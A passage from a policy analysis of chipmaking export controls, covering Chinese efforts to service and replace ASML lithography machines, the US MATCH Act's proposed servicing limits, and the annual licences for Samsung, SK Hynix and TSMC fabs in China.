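Chinese fabs have found other ways to get those upgrades. According to the Financial Times investigation, SMIC and other advanced fabs have bought wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control systems for their ASML machines on secondary markets. Some of the parts came from machines dismantled outside China, and others from suppliers whose legal position is doubtful. Independent engineers, including former lithography specialists, installed and calibrated them.

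Stages and sensors are sensible purchases because they largely determine overlay. A fab can replace them without touching the laser or the main lens. The work is still demanding, and a botched calibration could leave the machine worse than before.

Labour may be easier to find than parts. ASML had about 500 employees in China at the start of 2018 and expected to have more than 1,600 by the end of 2023, along with a training centre, a repair centre and 12 warehouses and logistics centres. Employees who leave ASML take some of their experience with them. Dutch licences can slow the supply of new parts and documents to China, but they can't remove what local engineers have already learned.

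The upgrades are also hard to police. A replacement stage might restore a machine to its original condition or be a newer version that performs better. An outsider would struggle to tell which, especially when ASML hasn't done the work.

It is unclear how much the fabs have gained, because there are no public figures for how many machines they have upgraded or how much overlay improved. Chinese fabs have continued to produce advanced chips, and SMIC now makes a Huawei phone processor, the Kirin 9030, on its newest process. But ASML was still providing basic maintenance while independent engineers improved the machines, so SMIC's output isn't evidence of how well third-party servicing would work alone. Keeping 300 machines running without any help from ASML would be much harder, and it is not known whether independent engineers could do it, since they haven't yet had to.

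### China's own immersion machines

In 2023, a Chinese semiconductor executive told the Financial Times that no chipmaker had "ever dared to activate" a home-grown lithography machine in its fab. The main Chinese maker, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), had prototyped a 90 nm dry machine in 2011 but sold hardly any. Fabs that could buy from ASML had no reason to use a worse machine.

In September 2025, the Financial Times reported that SMIC was testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a company founded in 2022 with links to Huawei. The newspaper compared the machine to ASML's NXT:1950i, which came out in 2008. SMIC hoped to use such machines in production from 2027.

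On 27 July 2026, The Information's *China Begins Mass Production of Homegrown DUV Chip Tools* reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had started manufacturing immersion machines. It planned to make about five in 2026 and 20 in 2027. The next day, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026), identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology Group. Aishengna has no website, and the identification rests on one anonymous source, who also said that the machine needs more testing and is far from matching ASML's. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines.

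Bits&Chips' *Precision makes headlines, productivity wins markets* called it highly unlikely that "a complete unknown" could suddenly produce an immersion machine fit for volume production. ASML itself needed years after its first prototypes to eliminate the defects caused by the water. Those defects are a strong reason for doubt, but the "complete unknown" argument is weaker because Aishengna has reportedly absorbed teams from both Yuliangsheng and SMEE, and SMEE has worked on lithography since 2002.

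Aishengna's machine can reportedly make 28 nm chips with single exposures and 7 nm chips with multipatterning. Nobody has published its overlay or speed, which would show whether a fab could use it for AI chips. ASML's best immersion machines process 330 wafers an hour. JP Morgan analysts, quoted by Reuters, said that having a handful of machines is not the same as having machines that stay accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers.

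The new machines also depend on foreign suppliers. Many critical components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output planned for 2026 to delays there. Each lithography machine works alongside a machine that coats the wafer with photoresist and develops it, and Tokyo Electron had 89% of the world market for these coating machines in 2022. Chinese companies supply less than 1% of the photoresist for immersion lithography. Three foreign makers hold more than 80% of the market for the lasers, and the best known Chinese laser is a prototype meant for machines generations older. A fab that replaced ASML with Aishengna would still be exposed to Japanese export controls.

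Forecasts of when China will overcome these obstacles differ by about a decade. The Swiss bank UBS expects volume production of immersion machines within two to five years, according to TrendForce's *China's DUV Could Reach High-Volume Production in 2–5 Years* (2026). The AI Futures Project expects machines that can make 7 nm chips to enter large-scale commercial use between 2032 and 2038, with 2035 as its middle estimate.

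The AI Futures Project based its dates on how long the same steps took ASML and the wider industry. The first experimental DUV machine came in 1988, 30 years before TSMC's 7 nm production in 2018. Adding 30 years to SMEE's founding in 2002 gives 2032. Starting instead from ASML's first commercial DUV machine in 1991 and SMEE's first comparable one in 2011 gives 2038. In another calculation, the project judged Yuliangsheng's 2025 prototype to be about as good as ASML's machines of 2007. From 2007, it took 8 years for ASML to produce a machine capable of 7 nm and 11 years for TSMC to use one commercially. Adding those periods to 2025 gives 2033 to 2036.

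The disagreement with UBS is partly about definitions, since a company could mass-produce immersion machines for 28 nm chips years before any of them could make AI chips. But the AI Futures dates also look somewhat late. They are based on China moving at the pace of the pioneers, although it can copy known solutions, take apart hundreds of ASML machines and hire people who worked on them. They also leave out AI, which the project expects to speed up software and simulation by an amount it can't estimate. However, Aishengna lacks world-class suppliers like Zeiss, which ASML had from the start.

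### The EUV prototype

China's EUV project is much further behind. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a prototype in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, completed early that year, could generate EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government wants chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project told Reuters that 2030 was more realistic.

The prototype depended on ASML's existing machines and former staff. It contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines and parts that intermediaries bought second-hand from ASML's suppliers. Around 100 recent graduates are reverse-engineering parts. Sources in the project said the prototype would have been "nearly impossible" without former ASML employees' knowledge.

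Chinese research on EUV light sources still falls short of commercial performance. A group at the Harbin Institute of Technology has reached about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 watts in ASML's production machines, so each exposure would take about six times as long. Another team, led by the former ASML scientist Lin Nan, converts 3.42% of its laser's energy into usable light, while a commercial source needs about 5.5%. The optics may be even harder to develop, since no Chinese company has experience close to Zeiss's.

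UBS thinks China is unlikely to develop EUV machines within the next decade, and the AI Futures Project's calculations give dates between 2037 and 2044 for large-scale commercial use. China could beat both forecasts for the same reasons as with immersion machines, but even the 2030 target is for first chips, not large-scale use. ASML shipped early demonstration machines in 2006, and TSMC didn't make 5 nm chips with EUV until 2020.

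### How fast dependence has fallen

Chinese fabs reduced their dependence on ASML's engineers for upgrades within about two years of the first Dutch controls, but replacing the machines is taking far longer. Aishengna's first five machines aren't yet in normal production, and they equal less than 2% of the 300 ASML immersion machines now in China. If Aishengna built 20 a year from 2027 onward, it would match that number in about 2041. If it built 20 in 2027 and doubled its output every year after that, it would get there in 2030, which would be extraordinarily fast for such a complicated product. Even then, its machines would probably be slower and less accurate than the ones they replaced.

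Chinese companies supplied 35% of the equipment that China's fabs bought in 2025, up from about 10% three years earlier. Their share passed 40% in etching and deposition but was 18% in lithography, mostly in machines for older chips and for packaging.

China's effort to build its own lithography machines goes back more than twenty years, but the Dutch export controls probably gave it the willing customers it had lacked. Aishengna was founded in August 2023, five months after the Dutch government announced the controls and weeks before they took effect. A lithography machine improves mainly through use in a working fab, where engineers can trace each fault. SMIC agreed to use Chinese machines this way only once it could no longer count on ASML.

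Partial restriction therefore gives a fab a strong reason to look for alternatives, while the maintenance that continues under licence gives it the time and income to do so. A complete withdrawal would take away that time but strengthen the reason. *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026) reports that ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of its own machines. ASML has billions of euros of Chinese sales to protect, but this part of its argument fits what has happened since 2023.

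A fab that depends on EUV would find it harder to do the same. SMIC could draw on a large second-hand trade in DUV parts and on engineers with decades of experience with similar machines. ASML counts only 26 retired EUV machines worldwide that could supply parts, and a fab that lost ASML's upgrades today would have no other supplier, probably until well into the 2030s.

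## The MATCH Act and its proposed limits on servicing

ASML has kept maintaining China's immersion machines because the Dutch government has let it. The US Congress is close to passing a law, the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, that could take that decision away from the Dutch. The act would press allies to restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking machines in China, and would put their companies under American controls if they didn't. The original bill would have ended nearly all servicing at China's advanced fabs. Later versions would let ASML apply for permission, but would still make it very hard to send spare parts.

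### What the original bill would do

Representative Michael Baumgartner introduced the House bill, H.R. 8170, on 2 April 2026 (U.S. House of Representatives, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act*, 2026). Senator Pete Ricketts introduced a similar bill, S. 4281, on 13 April (U.S. Senate, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act*, 2026). Each bill had sponsors from both parties.

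The House bill covers facilities based on what they make or who owns them. It covers any fab in China that makes advanced chips, except existing fabs that belong to companies from outside the "countries of concern", which include China, Russia and Iran. It also covers any facility that is or ever was owned or controlled by SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, the chipmaker Hua Hong, a Chinese equipment maker, or any of their affiliates or joint-venture partners.

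A SMIC fab making simple chips for washing machines would therefore lose its servicing along with the one making Huawei's AI chips. The 2022 American rules gave fabs a reason to stay below the thresholds, but a fab covered because of its owner couldn't regain servicing by changing what it makes.

The bill defines servicing broadly to include repair, calibration, software updates, training, remote diagnosis and advice on good maintenance practice. Providing any of these at a covered facility would require a licence, which officials would normally refuse under a policy of denial.

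US officials would have 60 days to list the machines and facilities, and would start negotiating with allies immediately. After 150 days they would have to certify whether the allies had adopted matching controls. They could extend the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if an ally was taking concrete steps to comply. After that, they would have to impose American controls on the ally's equipment.

The bill would apply US export law to a Dutch machine if the machine had any American content or was made with American technology. It would also cover machines containing chips presumably made with American equipment, which means almost any modern machine.

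The House bill would expire five years after becoming law, while the Senate bill has no expiry date. If the House version became law at the end of 2026, it would expire at the end of 2031, just before the earliest date the AI Futures Project gives for widespread use of Chinese machines that can make 7 nm chips. Congress could renew it, but Chinese fabs would know how long they might have to operate under its limits.

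### How the bill changed

Lawmakers soon began to scale back the bill. TrendForce's *U.S. Reportedly Considers Softening Proposed China Chip Tool Bill* (2026), citing Reuters, reported on 17 April that the revised version still restricted immersion machines throughout China. Baumgartner offered that version for a committee vote on 22 April (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, 2026). In June he proposed adding very similar text to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

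| | House bill, 2 April | Senate bill, 13 April | Committee text, April, and defence-bill amendment, June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing at covered facilities | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, policy of denial | Licence, no stated policy of denial |
| Allies' rules for shipments to covered facilities | Policy of denial | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 150 days | 240 days |
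| One-time extension | Up to 90 days | Up to 90 days | Up to 60 days |
| Expiry | After five years | None | After five years |

The committee text also covers fewer facilities. It no longer names Huawei or Hua Hong and omits the clause on joint-venture partners, although their fabs in China would still be covered if they made advanced chips. For SMIC, YMTC and CXMT, the restrictions apply to facilities that the US government already bars from using American tools, according to *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, a reposted news report.

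Lawmakers removed the MATCH Act's policy of denial for servicing but kept a presumption of denial for shipments of machines, parts and other goods. The main clauses on servicing now require a licence without specifying how officials should decide on applications. Reports that lawmakers removed a blanket presumption of denial are therefore only partly right.

Even the change on servicing is ambiguous. Officials would have to certify each year that they review servicing applications "under the same standard". Because the phrase directly follows a clause about the presumption of denial for shipments, it could refer to that presumption, or it could mean only that the United States and its allies should treat applications alike. An administration that wanted to refuse nearly all servicing applications could choose the stricter reading.

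The rule on shipments may matter more than the rule on servicing. With a servicing licence, an ASML engineer could recalibrate a machine in Shanghai, but a replacement sensor would be a separate shipment that officials would normally refuse. The presumption of refusal also covers transfers within China, so ASML couldn't freely use the stock in its Chinese warehouses. Unless officials made an exception for spare parts, ASML could be unable to get the parts for repairs it was licensed to do. If the Netherlands didn't adopt matching controls, the United States would have to prohibit shipments to covered facilities altogether.

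The June amendment made some concessions to allies. US officials would have to consult them when deciding which machines and facilities to list, and could keep the certifications about each ally's controls confidential. An allied government could then tighten its rules with less public embarrassment.

### Where the bill stands

As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act is not law. Its best chance of becoming law is through the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. The House passed its version of the bill on 22 July, according to Ripon Advance's *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA* (2026), but it is unclear whether that version contained Baumgartner's amendment.

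On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding a group of chip measures to the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Scott's approval was the last one needed because House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the MATCH Act and two bills on AI chips. Negotiators aim to settle the defence bill by 20 December. Both chambers would then have to pass it and the president sign it.

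Congress had not released the final text when Faisal wrote on 4 December. He reported that ASML would need US permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than being banned outright, which fits the April changes. But he gave the deadline for allies as 150 days, not the 240 in the later House texts. Negotiators may have restored the shorter deadline, or Faisal may have taken the number from the original bill. If the act became law on 31 December, 150 days would run out on 30 May 2027 and 240 days on 28 August. The 60-day extension would move the August deadline to 27 October.

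### How long the machines would last

Supporters of a servicing ban argue that it would make China's existing machines obsolete within a few years. In *The Lithography Loophole*, a report for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) argue for restricting servicing as well as sales, because stopping new sales would not affect the several hundred DUV machines China already has. They expect those machines to be capable of printing millions of high-end dies (individual chips) in 2026, which Huawei would package into AI accelerators.

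ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that ASML and Tokyo Electron keep full-time staff at fabs to do preventive maintenance, calibrate machines and swap parts. It says some experts suggest that all the advanced machines would be inoperable within a year without this servicing, but it doesn't name them. Published engineering estimates that support either that figure or the claim of a few years are hard to find.

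The earlier failure model can at least show what the claims imply. The table gives the share of machines that would still be running if ASML stopped all support, depending on how often each machine needs a part that only ASML can supply.

| Each machine needs such a part, on average, every | After 1 year, no spares | After 1 year, one spare each | After 3 years, no spares | After 3 years, one spare each |
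|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | under 1% | 2% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 4 months | 5% | 20% | under 1% | under 1% |
| 1 year | 37% | 74% | 5% | 20% |
| 3 years | 72% | 96% | 37% | 74% |

Nearly all the machines would stop within a year only if each needed an irreplaceable part at least every four months and the fabs had almost no spares. That failure rate seems too high for immersion machines, which lack the droplet generators and collectors that wear out so quickly in EUV machines. Chinese fabs also know this law may be coming and have had months to stockpile parts. "A few years" is more plausible for most of the fleet, though that estimate also depends on a failure rate that nobody outside ASML and its customers seems to know.

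A machine could become useless for AI chips long before it stopped running. In the earlier example of a chip that needs 19 multipatterning masks, 68% of chips are good if each mask has a 98% chance of being aligned well enough. If that chance falls to 95%, only 38% are good. This sensitivity to alignment is probably the best reason to expect a servicing ban to work quickly, because ASML's engineers are hardest to replace for calibration.

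However, AI chips need few lithography machines. Suppose Huawei wants five million dies a year, each of 6 square centimetres. A wafer has room for about 90 of them, and at the 43% yield estimated earlier about 39 would work, so SMIC would have to process roughly 130,000 wafers. If each wafer needs 40 immersion exposures and each machine averages half its rated speed of 330 wafers an hour, four machines could handle all the wafers. The numbers of dies and exposures are guesses, but even if SMIC needed five times as many machines, that would be only 20 of the 300 or so in China.

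China could therefore lose nine-tenths of its immersion machines and still print Huawei's processors, if SMIC had the working machines and could keep them accurate. The others could supply spare parts. Moving machines between fabs would be slow and risky without ASML's help, but SMIC already has many immersion machines.

Lithography machines might not be the first to fail, however. The ban would also apply to Tokyo Electron's coating machines. A fab needs every type of machine to work, and China might find some of the others harder to maintain.

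AI accelerators also need a lot of DRAM, and memory makers would be less able to concentrate production on a few good machines. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* warns that abruptly ending ASML's sales or servicing would reduce output at CXMT and YMTC and raise memory prices during a shortage that many expect to last well into the 2030s. Buyers of servers and phones in the United States would pay some of the cost. A full ban would probably hurt China's production of memory and ordinary chips before it stopped production of Huawei's processors, though a memory shortage could still limit how many finished accelerators Huawei can sell.

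No large fab with established production is known to have lost all its foreign servicing, so the closest precedents don't show what would happen if one did. YMTC could still call on Dutch and Japanese engineers, a gap that the MATCH Act would close, and Jinhua had barely started production.

### Fouquet's argument against a ban

In November 2026 ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued that under a ban others would service China's machines, and ASML would lose its knowledge of them and its control over them.

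Some of this is already happening at SMIC, where independent engineers have been upgrading ASML's machines. A ban on servicing advanced fabs would also leave many of ASML's employees in China with little to do, and Chinese maintenance companies would be eager to hire them.

Fouquet also makes a good point about knowledge. Engineers who visit a fab every week learn which machines are running, how hard the fab is working them and which parts are wearing out. ASML would lose that information under a strict ban, because even remote diagnosis counts as servicing. The Dutch government would then have less reliable information for setting its export controls. But ASML's presence didn't prevent the unofficial upgrades, so knowing about the machines gives it only limited control over them.

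The argument is weaker on how quickly others could take over servicing. Independent engineers haven't yet had to manage without ASML, and Chinese fabs probably wouldn't keep paying ASML so much if they could already get equally good servicing elsewhere. ASML would lose that money under a ban, so Fouquet has an obvious reason to play down the damage to China.

Supporters of the Act could accept nearly everything Fouquet said. If independent servicing is slower and less accurate, China makes fewer advanced chips in the meantime, which is what supporters want. Fouquet is probably right about the outcome after five or ten years, but the first two or three would probably be difficult for Chinese fabs, as supporters expect. Much of the disagreement is about how much those early years matter. Someone who expects AI to change the balance of power before 2030 would care a lot about them, while someone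 who expects a longer contest would worry more about creating a permanent rival to ASML.

The softened version of the bill avoids part of this trade-off. If ASML's engineers can keep servicing the machines under renewable licences, they retain their knowledge of them, and a government can still threaten to refuse the next licence. This preserves more leverage than a ban, which uses most of it up at once. But it would work only if officials approved enough spare parts for fabs to find ASML's servicing worth keeping.

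### The revenue at stake

Analysts at the bank JPMorgan estimate that if the act becomes law, ASML's revenue could be 10% lower than projected and its earnings per share about 12% lower (Pascoe, *JP Morgan analysts say US law will cut ASML revenue by 10%*, 2026). In the worst case, ASML could lose half of its revenue from servicing immersion machines. IO+ cites a higher estimate from the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad*, that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk.

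These estimates are closer than they seem. Judging by its first three quarters, ASML should sell about €40 billion of machines and services in 2026. It expects about 20% of its revenue to come from China, which would be €8 billion, or around $9 billion. The newspaper's figure is therefore close to ASML's total expected sales in China, and JPMorgan's is about half that total.

The Act would hurt ASML but would not come close to putting it out of business. Most of the lost revenue would come from sales of new machines, because servicing in China brings in much less. ASML could sell some of those machines to other customers, given how strong demand has been.

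### Dutch objections

The Dutch government has opposed the bill since at least May, when IO+'s *Government clashes with U.S. over strict ASML export rules* (2026) described the American pressure to restrict maintenance further. It mainly objects that Washington would be making rules for Dutch companies. In November a foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). The government has also cited the economic risk (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026).

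The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, said in late November that he would raise the bill with President Trump at the G20 summit in Miami in December. He called it "disproportionate and unacceptable", Faisal (2026) reported in *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act*. Trump is unlikely to veto a whole defence bill for ASML's sake. But his officials would write the regulations and decide on the licences, so Jetten could still gain something from the meeting after Congress had passed the act.

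The Dutch government already requires licences for parts and software for many of the same machines, so it doesn't object to controlling servicing in principle. It could also keep Washington from imposing its own controls by adopting ones with the same practical effect. For covered fabs, though, it would then normally have to refuse shipments that it now judges case by case. The bill's definition of servicing also covers much more than the Dutch rules do.

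### China's response

China objected in July, when American lawmakers moved to add the three export-control measures to the defence bill. Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described the move as a new escalation in the two countries' technology rivalry.

China has also prepared a more practical response by issuing decrees in 2026 that penalise companies for breaking contracts to obey foreign sanctions. If the United States refused ASML a licence to service a fab, ASML could face American penalties for doing the work and Chinese penalties for stopping. It has staff, warehouses and a repair centre in China that the Chinese authorities could act against.

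ASML could reduce the risk by letting its service contracts expire instead of breaking them, since most last for a set period. Some would expire during the 240 days allowed for negotiations. But Chinese officials might treat refusing to renew a contract as the same offence as breaking one.

Beijing would also have reasons to hold back. Most Chinese fabs make older kinds of chips, and many would still need ASML's help with machines the act doesn't cover. If Beijing punished ASML severely, those fabs could lose that help too. The decrees may therefore work best as a threat before the United States decides on a licence. If Washington cut off more of ASML's business in China, Beijing would have less to lose by carrying out the threat.

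## Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC fabs in China under conditional licences

Some of China's largest fabs belong to South Korean and Taiwanese companies. Samsung makes NAND flash in Xi'an, SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian, and TSMC makes logic chips in Nanjing. YMTC lost its American support in October 2022 because it made the same kinds of chips, but the US government has let these foreign-owned fabs keep receiving American machines, parts and technical help. Since the end of 2025 it has given permission one year at a time, on the stated condition that the fabs keep running without expanding or upgrading their technology. Of the arrangements now in use, this one comes closest to making support depend on how a fab operates.

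### What a validated end user could receive

Normally, an American supplier needs a licence each time it sends a controlled item to a restricted fab. Under the validated end user (VEU) programme, which dates from 2007, the US government vets the buyer instead. Any supplier can then send that buyer the approved items without a licence.

The approval names particular facilities and lists what each may receive, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revocation of Validated End-User Authorizations in the People's Republic of China* (2025). The list varies by company and can include goods, software and technology, but never items controlled for missile technology or crime control reasons. A fab with a broad list could therefore get replacement parts, software updates and repair instructions without waiting for permission.

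A committee from the State, Defense, Energy and Commerce departments decides who qualifies. Applicants have to promise to use the items only for civil purposes, keep records and let American officials visit. Under the programme's original rules, exporters also had to report their shipments each year, so officials could compare those reports with the fab's records and, on a visit, with the machines on the floor.

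These checks work well for confirming where a machine is. They work less well for establishing how it has been used, because a visitor sees the fab on one day and the fab keeps the production records. American officials also can't inspect a building in Xi'an without the Chinese government's permission. Public results of any inspections at these fabs are hard to find.

### From waivers to annual licences

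Samsung and SK Hynix received temporary waivers soon after the October 2022 rules. A year later BIS, the US export control office, extended the permission by updating their validated end-user (VEU) listings, which had no expiry date. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reports that BIS had worked with the South Korean government to avoid disrupting chip supplies.

On 29 August 2025, the Trump administration revoked the validated end-user (VEU) status of Samsung's fab in China and both of SK Hynix's, including Dalian, which was still listed under its previous owner, Intel. The Bureau of Industry and Security objected in *Department of Commerce Closes Export Controls Loophole for Foreign-Owned Semiconductor Fabs* (2025) that no American-owned fab in China had the same privilege. The revocation took effect on 31 December 2025, and TSMC's Nanjing fab lost its status on the same day, according to the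 law firm ArentFox Schiff's summary, *BIS Revokes VEU Authorizations for Foreign-Owned Chip Factories in China*.

BIS gave the companies 120 days to apply for ordinary licences. It said it intended to approve licences to operate their existing fabs, but not licences to "expand capacity or upgrade technology at fabs in China".

It also expected the change to produce 1,000 more licence applications a year, or nearly three a day, each taking about half an hour to fill in. It had expected only 25 from its 2022 end-use limit, so this time it evidently expected the supplies to continue. Filling in the forms would cost far less than having machines stand idle while officials decided.

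The companies avoided most of this with annual licences. On 30 December 2025, the day before the old status ended, The Star published a Reuters report, *US approves Samsung, SK Hynix chipmaking tool shipments to China for 2026* (2025), that both Korean companies had permission for 2026. TSMC announced an annual licence for Nanjing two days later. Samsung and SK Hynix must reapply every year from 2027, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). As of 5 December 2026, nobody had announced a decision for 2027, which means little because the last one came so late in the year.

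The licences aren't public. If they set quantities for each part, a fab has to predict at the start of the year how many of each it will need. Suppose it expects to use 100 of a commonly replaced part and four of a rarely replaced one, and failures happen at random. To be 95% sure of having enough, it would have to request about 117 of the common part, 17% more than it expects to use, and eight of the rare one, which is double. A regulator could easily suspect the fab of stockpiling, and might be right, since a fab worried about next year's licence has good reason to do so.

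### Maintenance, upgrades and expansion

The line between maintaining a fab and upgrading it is much less clear than the published terms imply. If a worn module is no longer in production, its replacement may be newer and better. NAND fabs pose a further problem because they can increase their output without processing more wafers.

If a fab processing 100,000 wafers of 128-layer NAND a month converted to 286 layers, it might be able to process only 80,000 with the same machines, because taller stacks take longer to deposit and etch. If each layer held as much data as before, the fab's memory output would still rise by 79%. The conversion would be a technology upgrade however capacity was measured, but a regulator counting wafers would see capacity fall by a fifth, while one counting bits would see a large expansion.

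Samsung is doing this kind of conversion in Xi'an. 凤凰网's *消息称三星、SK海力士升级中国工厂，生产更先进闪存芯片* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report based on four unnamed people, describes a project internally called "Monami". Samsung aims to process 5,000 wafers of 286-layer NAND a month there by December 2026 and 40,000 a month by December 2027. It told Reuters that the upgrade complied with US export rules and that it was neither expanding capacity nor building a new fab.

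*AI memory crunch has a surprisingly simple fix* (2026), in the Chinese state media outlet Global Times, gives somewhat higher figures for Samsung's second Xi'an plant, a rise from roughly 10,000 wafers a month to 50,000 within a year. It reports that Samsung will convert older lines and install extra electroplating equipment in its existing workshops. Adding machines to an existing building could count as expansion, upgrading or neither, depending on how the licence defines those terms.

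| Fab | Product | Before | Reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samsung, Xi'an | NAND | 128 layers, then 236 | 286 layers, under way |
| SK Hynix, Dalian | NAND | 192 layers | 240 layers or more, planned |
| SK Hynix, Wuxi | DRAM | 1z process | the newer 1a process, already installed |

All three fabs have therefore upgraded or plan to, although BIS said in August 2025 that it didn't intend to license upgrades. Part of the reason is that 2025 was the last year in which SK Hynix could bring in American machines without individual licences. Its spending on equipment for its Chinese fabs grew tenfold that year, with about 90% of the transactions at Wuxi, according to Korean press reports relayed by TrendForce. Rising demand for memory would have been a good reason to spend anyway, but the deadline must have contributed.

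The companies can also do some of the work with machines they already have, or with Japanese and European ones that need no American licence. SK Hynix has moved equipment from its Korean fabs to China and sent ageing machines back.

But the US government seems to have been more flexible than its statement suggested. Reuters's sources said SK Hynix had permission to make NAND of up to 240 layers in Dalian, well above what the fab makes now. The company might also ask to develop chips with more than 300 layers there, to prepare for making them in the United States. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자·SK하이닉스, 中 공장서 첨단 낸드 생산 추진*, adds that Reuters couldn't establish how much of the equipment for either company's upgrade Washington had approved. The permission for 240 layers may be older than the August 2025 policy.

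Washington has been stricter about capacity. SK Hynix asked to put American machines into an empty part of the Dalian fab, known as Mod B, to increase production. *美 상무부, SK하이닉스 中 다롄 공장 증설용 장비 허가 보류…뉴욕 투자에도 영향* (이, 2026) reported in November, citing Reuters, that the Commerce Department had put the request on hold without formally refusing it. Filling an empty hall with machines is clearly expansion, so restrictions on it are probably the easiest part of the policy to enforce.

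### What the companies did about the uncertainty

Neither Samsung nor SK Hynix has pulled back from China. TechNode (2026) reports that together they invested 1.5 trillion won (about $1 billion) in their Chinese fabs in 2025. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix step up China NAND upgrades*, expects both to increase spending on equipment at their Chinese NAND plants through 2027, even though access to Western machines is becoming less predictable. Some of this spending could be an effort to install equipment while they still have permission.

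Samsung and SK Hynix have also been evaluating etching machines from AMEC, a Shanghai equipment maker, for their Chinese fabs, according to a Reuters report carried by Gulf Times in August 2026. Two of the sources said the tests had begun about two years earlier, when it was unclear whether Washington would keep letting American machines in. Samsung has denied the report, and the tests haven't led to any decision on wider use. Wider use would give AMEC two of the most demanding customers in the industry and reduce US leverage over their fabs. SMIC went through something similar with Chinese lithography machines, but it was already a target of US policy, whereas Washington wants to keep supplying Samsung and SK Hynix.

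Staying within the limits also hurts the companies commercially. YMTC's share of China's NAND market rose from 28% in 2025 to 38.5% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the research firm Omdia. Samsung's fell from 36% to 33.5% and SK Hynix's from 20% to 17%. The two Korean companies lost 5.5 percentage points between them, so the licences can't explain all of YMTC's 10.5-point gain. The rest came from other suppliers.

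SK Hynix's NAND in Dalian is reportedly limited to 240 layers. YMTC has begun making NAND with 294, although 권 reports that most of its output still has 160 or 232. The fab that follows American rules may therefore have to make less advanced memory than the one that lost American support. Such a limit becomes harder to defend each year unless the regulator keeps raising it.

### Why the companies have cooperated

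There is no public report that any of these companies has broken its terms. This is only modest evidence that the conditions work, since outsiders don't know most of the terms, and BIS seems to have allowed at least some of the upgrades the companies wanted most, which would make the terms easier to follow.

The companies would still have had good reasons to obey a stricter licence. Xi'an makes about 40% of Samsung's NAND. The other 60%, and all of Samsung's DRAM and logic chips, come from fabs outside China that also need machines and parts from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. By disobeying, Samsung would risk supplies to all its fabs for a small gain at Xi'an. SK Hynix and TSMC are in much the same position. YMTC, by contrast, had no large foreign business to protect, and its government wanted it to hold out.

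The owners' home governments also prefer cooperation. South Korea depends on the United States for its defence and could negotiate for its companies, as it did in 2023. China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, called the American revocation "driven by selfishness". But China had little reason to punish the Korean companies, whose fabs employ Chinese workers and supply Chinese customers.

Annual renewal gives BIS more flexibility. Under the old VEU status, it had to revoke a standing permission to tighten controls, which was a public and confrontational step. Now it can let a licence lapse or approve a shorter list of items. It can also loosen a limit that has become pointless, such as a layer count that Chinese fabs have passed. But the companies never get more than a year of certainty, and a fab takes several years to pay for itself, which surely explains some of their hedging.

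The chipmakers also have leverage over the United States. If Samsung has about 25% of the world's NAND shipments and Xi'an makes 40% of Samsung's output, that site accounts for roughly a tenth of the world's supply. Cutting it off during a memory shortage would hurt American data centres almost at once. SK Hynix can also bargain with its potential $45 billion investment in New York, which *US chip strategy can't succeed without South Korea* (Lee, 2026) discusses. *美상무부, SK하닉 中공장에 장비 반입 허가 보류* (이데일리, 2026) reports that the delay over Dalian is disrupting that plan.

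The MATCH Act would exempt existing foreign-owned fabs from its rule on advanced facilities. 고 (2026), in *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동*, still expects the act to make production and upgrades in China harder for Samsung and SK Hynix, while also slowing their Chinese rivals.

### What these licences don't control

The published terms limit how much a fab can make and how advanced its technology can be, but not the features of individual chips. Samsung can sell 286-layer chips from Xi'an for either phones or AI data centres. A rule that a fab may make only compliant AI chips would have to distinguish between designs made on the same machines with the same process.

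Capacity and layer counts are also unusually convenient to regulate because they change over months, the owner decides them, and outsiders can check them by counting machines or cutting open a chip. Samsung and SK Hynix design their own memory, so a regulator has only one company to deal with at each fab. TSMC's Nanjing fab is a closer match for AI chips because it prints other companies' designs, but the August 2025 policy treats it like the memory fabs and doesn't require it to turn any design away.

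None of the Samsung, SK Hynix or TSMC fabs in China has an EUV machine. None has openly defied its licence terms either, so the US government has never had to decide whether to cut off a large, profitable fab owned by a company from an allied country.

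## How support could be tied to making only compliant AI chips

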